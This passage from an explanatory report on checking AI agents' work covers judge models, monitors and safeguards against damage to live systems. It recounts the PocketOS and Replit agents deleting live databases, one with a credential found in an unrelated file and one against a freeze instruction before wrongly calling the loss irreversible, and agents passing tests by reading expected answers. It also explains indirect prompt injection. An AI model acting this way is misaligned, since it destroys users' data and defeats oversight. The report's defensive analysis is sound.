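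Wei and colleagues improved the checks in *OpenComputer* by comparing them with a language model's independent judgements. For each program, an agent carried out about 15 fairly easy tasks. The checking code and the model then judged the same final state, one requirement at a time. Where they disagreed and the code was at fault, the developers' system revised the code and reran it on the saved result. The system could not change the task or the record of the run to force agreement. This method misses any error that the code and the model both make.

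A test case that no agent can pass honestly can reveal cheating with almost no effort. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes experiments in which some agents read the expected answers in a folder of earlier evaluation results. The test set happened to include an impossible case, and the agents that had read the answers passed it. A developer could add such a case on purpose, although it would catch only agents that copy the answer to that case.

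A second model can also monitor an agent while it works. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a monitor that compared the agent's work with the tools' structured outputs reduced made-up answers and helped agents recover from failures. Models were less dependable at describing how an agent had behaved. Two of them agreed only moderately on these descriptions (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement rose to 0.91 when they judged only whether the answer matched the known correct one. A monitor should therefore compare specific values where it can. Using one adds the cost of another model to each run.

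### What a person should review

People can't check everything an agent produces. *SpecBench* notes that coding agents write more than any developer can read, which leaves the tests as the main safeguard. For *OWE-Bench* and *ChipArc*, people reviewed only the cases that an automatic search had flagged. This is more practical and saves a great deal of time, but people never see the errors that the search misses.

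The reviewer should open the exported file in the program that will use it, because the agent's summary and previews can both be wrong. For the bracket, that means viewing it next to the part it bolts to, where a hole on the wrong side would be obvious. A person can't see stress or a missing start signal, so those still have to be measured. The reviewer can ask for the record of the tool call that made the measurement and confirm that it ran on the final version of the file.

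## Damage to live systems and untrusted text

Reviewing an agent's finished work is enough only if the user can discard the work and start again. An agent connected to a live database or a shared project can destroy something before anyone reviews the result. It also reads manuals, files and web pages that strangers may have written, and it may act on what it reads.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. About a day later, before PocketOS got its data back, founder Jer Crane described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

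The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test version of the software that customers don't use. It hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (storage that holds a database's files) at the hosting company Railway. This required an access token, a string that proves to an API that the caller has permission, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's API immediately deleted the volume, which held the live data.

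When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that only staging would be affected. It also said it had not checked whether staging and the live system shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such a statement from patterns in text, without truly understanding what it did. Crane and Railway both published the delete request but not the steps before it, so the agent's statement is the only evidence that it did not read the documentation.

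The agent could have learned from Railway's documentation that the deletion was permanent, but not that this particular volume held live data. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* contains the warning "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." A Railway employee quoted this warning to a customer who had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same command on 13 April (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Railway's *Backups* adds that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

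Before deleting the volume, the agent needed to query Railway's API, which can list a project's volumes and return a volume's details in a specific environment, such as staging or the live system. Those details could have shown that the live system was using the volume. Checking after the deletion would have revealed the loss, but by then the agent could not have restored the data.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so the API treated it like a request from any other script. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the API did not. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so the same 48-hour window would almost certainly have prevented the loss. Railway has since added the window to the API and to the deletion of backups.

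Railway also recovered the data. In the meantime, PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup and was reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The token allowed far more than its job required. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, including tokens limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear.

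### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a Replit coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a freeze, when it had instructions to change nothing. The app was only a demo, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, although the data was real.

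The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. An empty result can mean that no records match, that the query failed, or that it went to the wrong database. The agent could have distinguished these cases by checking which database it was connected to and counting the rows in a table that should have contained data. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so it is unclear what the agent checked.

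The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, so checking it would have corrected the mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The missing documentation may explain the wrong answer about recovery, but it doesn't explain why the agent deleted the data against a direct instruction.

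Masad called the deletion unacceptable. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app. In response, it started separating test data from live data and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Replit's current documentation describes a stricter arrangement. The agent can edit the development database but can only read the live one, through a copy that may be slightly behind. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. First, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and asks for approval. The user still has to understand the question, because if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, Replit drops the data in that column.

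### Checking before an edit that can't be undone

The usual verification loop edits first and measures afterwards. This works when a failed edit is easy to reverse. When it isn't, the agent has to do most of its checking in advance. An agent with a good reason to delete a volume could proceed like this:

1. Look up what the command deletes and whether anything can bring it back.
2. Query the volume's name, the environments that use it, the time of the last write, and the location of its backups.
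3. Do a dry run, which lists what the command would change without changing it.
4. Show that list to a person and wait for approval.
5. Take the volume out of use, but keep the data for a set period.
6. Check that the live system still works, and restore the volume if it doesn't.
7. Delete the data permanently when the period ends.

Step 5, often called a soft delete, makes the edit reversible for a while, so the agent can use an ordinary verification loop in step 6. The period should be long enough for someone to notice a problem that the agent's check missed. Railway allows 48 hours, and Replit allows seven days after a user removes a live database.

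A dry run's usefulness depends on which consequences the program lists. For PocketOS, a message that the command would delete one volume would have been accurate, but a message naming the live system and the backups would have been more useful. The list can also go out of date if someone changes the project before the real command runs, so the program should compare revision numbers and require a new dry run if they differ.

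Working on a copy removes much of the danger if the copy really is separate from the live system. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but the token it found also worked outside that environment. Maxon's agentic licences let an agent run its own copy of Cinema 4D, and the robot agent in an earlier section worked on a virtual controller. In both cases a person can inspect the result before it affects the artist's main scene or a real factory.

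### Undo in CLI-Anything

The command-line wrappers in CLI-Anything keep a project's state in a JSON file, which makes it easy to save earlier versions. Yang and colleagues give the example of their FreeCAD wrapper, which saves a snapshot containing a complete copy of the project, the time and a short description. It adds the snapshot to an undo list, empties the redo list and marks the project as modified.

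Suppose an agent moves a hole from 18.5 mm to 20.5 mm and then to 22 mm, with a snapshot before each move. Undoing once restores the version with the hole at 20.5 mm, and redoing brings back 22 mm. If the agent undoes the second move and then widens the hole, the wrapper empties the redo list, because restoring the old 22 mm version would undo the widening.

Complete copies are simple and reliable, but they take up space. 200 snapshots of a 5 MB project would use about 1 GB. Saving only the differences would take less space, but the wrapper would need a correct way to reverse every kind of edit.

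CLI-Anything has other safeguards. Its builders write the commands that read a project before the ones that change it, so the agent can inspect the state first. The standard design also includes a dry-run mode. The session-file lock described earlier works only if the operating system supports it, and it doesn't prevent a bad edit.

Undo can restore only what is in the snapshot. A snapshot of the project's JSON file doesn't include an older image that an export has overwritten, or a file that the agent has deleted elsewhere on the disk. Undo also can't reverse effects outside the computer. If the agent has emailed a drawing to a supplier or sent a part to a milling machine, undoing the edit corrects the project but doesn't recall the email or restore the metal that was cut. Other people may also have copied the wrong version by then.

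Whether a safeguard works also depends on how the agent makes a change. Claude Code can rewind edits made with its file-editing tools but not changes made through shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's page on file checkpointing adds that edits by subagents, helpers that do part of the main agent's job, are generally not covered either. Railway's 48-hour delay similarly protected people using the dashboard but not scripts using the API. A safeguard has to cover every way the agent can make the change, or be built into the system that carries it out.

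### Approval and permissions

Written rules didn't prevent either deletion. Lemkin's agent was instructed to make no changes without approval. The PocketOS agent's instructions prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, but the rule's purpose was clear enough. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the systems it acts on must enforce the limits.

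The harness or the program can hold a dangerous command until a person approves it. The request should show what will happen in terms the person can judge. Most users would learn very little from a request to delete volume 3d2c42fb, but they would probably stop if asked to delete the live bookings database and all its backups. It makes more sense to let reversible edits through and ask only about deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, because people asked about every small edit would soon start approving requests without reading them.

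The approval also has to come through a channel that the agent can't use. Crane suggests having the user type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. An agent can also type a name, so requiring one would mostly guard against accidental clicks. A text message is better, as long as the agent has no access to the phone.

Limiting an agent's permissions can protect live systems without relying on anyone's attention. In the GitHub experiment, removing login details worked better than giving the agent instructions. A token that could manage only domains would have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting the volume, whatever it had guessed.

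Railway now promotes its MCP server as a safer way to give agents access. The server offers a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue", which is too strong, because the agent could still misuse any tool in the set. An agent with shell access could also bypass the server if it found an old token on the disk, much as the PocketOS agent did. Setting up the server therefore has to include deleting old credentials.

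### Instructions hidden in text

The agents in these two cases made their own mistakes. An agent can also do damage by following instructions that someone has planted in the text it reads, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

A conventional program keeps commands and data apart. If a drawing contains the words "delete all layers", a CAD program displays the words and leaves the layers alone. A language model has no firm boundary between the two. The harness puts the user's request, the tool declarations, the manual pages and the query results into one sequence of tokens, and the model bases its next output on all of them. Markers can show where each piece came from, and training can teach the model to give more weight to the user's words. But the model has only learned these distinctions, so it can still treat text from a query result as a command.

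An agent often needs to follow instructions in documents, so telling it to ignore them all wouldn't work. In the bolt-hole example, the agent succeeded only after following the manual's instruction to rebuild the part. The agent has to judge whether an instruction helps with what the user asked for, but an attacker can write hostile text that looks helpful.

Untrusted text can reach the agent in several ways. Whoever writes an MCP server also writes its tool declarations, and many harnesses send these to the model before it has chosen a tool. Skills and project instruction files pose an added risk because the agent expects to follow them. Query results can contain object names, comments and log messages written by a customer or supplier. A manual included with the program is usually safer, since the user already trusts the company that made the program.

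Studies of outdated instruction files and mismatched web pages showed that agents readily act on text that is accidentally wrong. In the web-page study, an automatic check helped, but warnings in the prompt did not. Neither study tested hostile instructions, so the results don't show how often an attack would succeed. Hostile text might mislead agents more often than accidental errors do, because an attacker can tailor it to the agent, or less often, because developers train models to resist suspicious requests.

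Security work is a demanding test for agents because they may have to read malicious code and logs. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet put firm limits on the agents' authority or made their behaviour easy to audit.

Developers can reduce the harm from hostile instructions even if the model can't always recognise them. Tools can return numbers and fixed codes by default, and free text only when the agent needs it. A comment field can contain a hostile instruction, but a number such as a hole's position can't. Developers can also divide the work between two models. One reads the supplier's documents but has no tools for changing anything, and it passes a few specified values to the other, which does the editing. Hostile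 text could still make the first model pass on a wrong dimension, but it would be much less likely to make the second one delete a project.

### Choosing what the agent can reach

Each new tool or source of documents lets the agent check more, but it can also create new risks. The table gives some examples.

| Access | What it lets the agent check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed copy of the manual | Commands and their arguments | The copy may be out of date |
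| Web search | Recent changes and fixes for errors | A page may contain hostile instructions |
| Read-only access to the live project | Current dimensions and settings | Comments may contain hostile instructions, and confidential data may leak |
| Editing a separate copy | What an edit does | The copy may differ from the live project |
| Editing the live project | Whether the final result is right | The agent may destroy or overwrite work |
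| Unrestricted shell | Almost any file or program on the computer | The agent may find credentials or bypass other safeguards |

Removing all access would prevent most of this damage, but agents would go back to guessing, which tools are meant to prevent. Read-only access to both staging and the live system would have let the PocketOS agent find out what used the volume. Allowing it to edit only staging would have kept the live data safe, provided that Railway treated any volume shared with the live system as live.

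An agent poses the most risk when it both reads untrusted text and can change something valuable. If it searches the web but edits only a disposable copy, it can waste time or produce a bad design, but the original stays intact. Restricting an agent that edits the live project to reviewed documents gives strangers fewer ways to influence it, though it can still make mistakes. A CAD team could let one agent research and test a change on a copy, then have an engineer review the change and apply it to the shared project. This takes longer, so it is most worthwhile when the original would be hard to replace.
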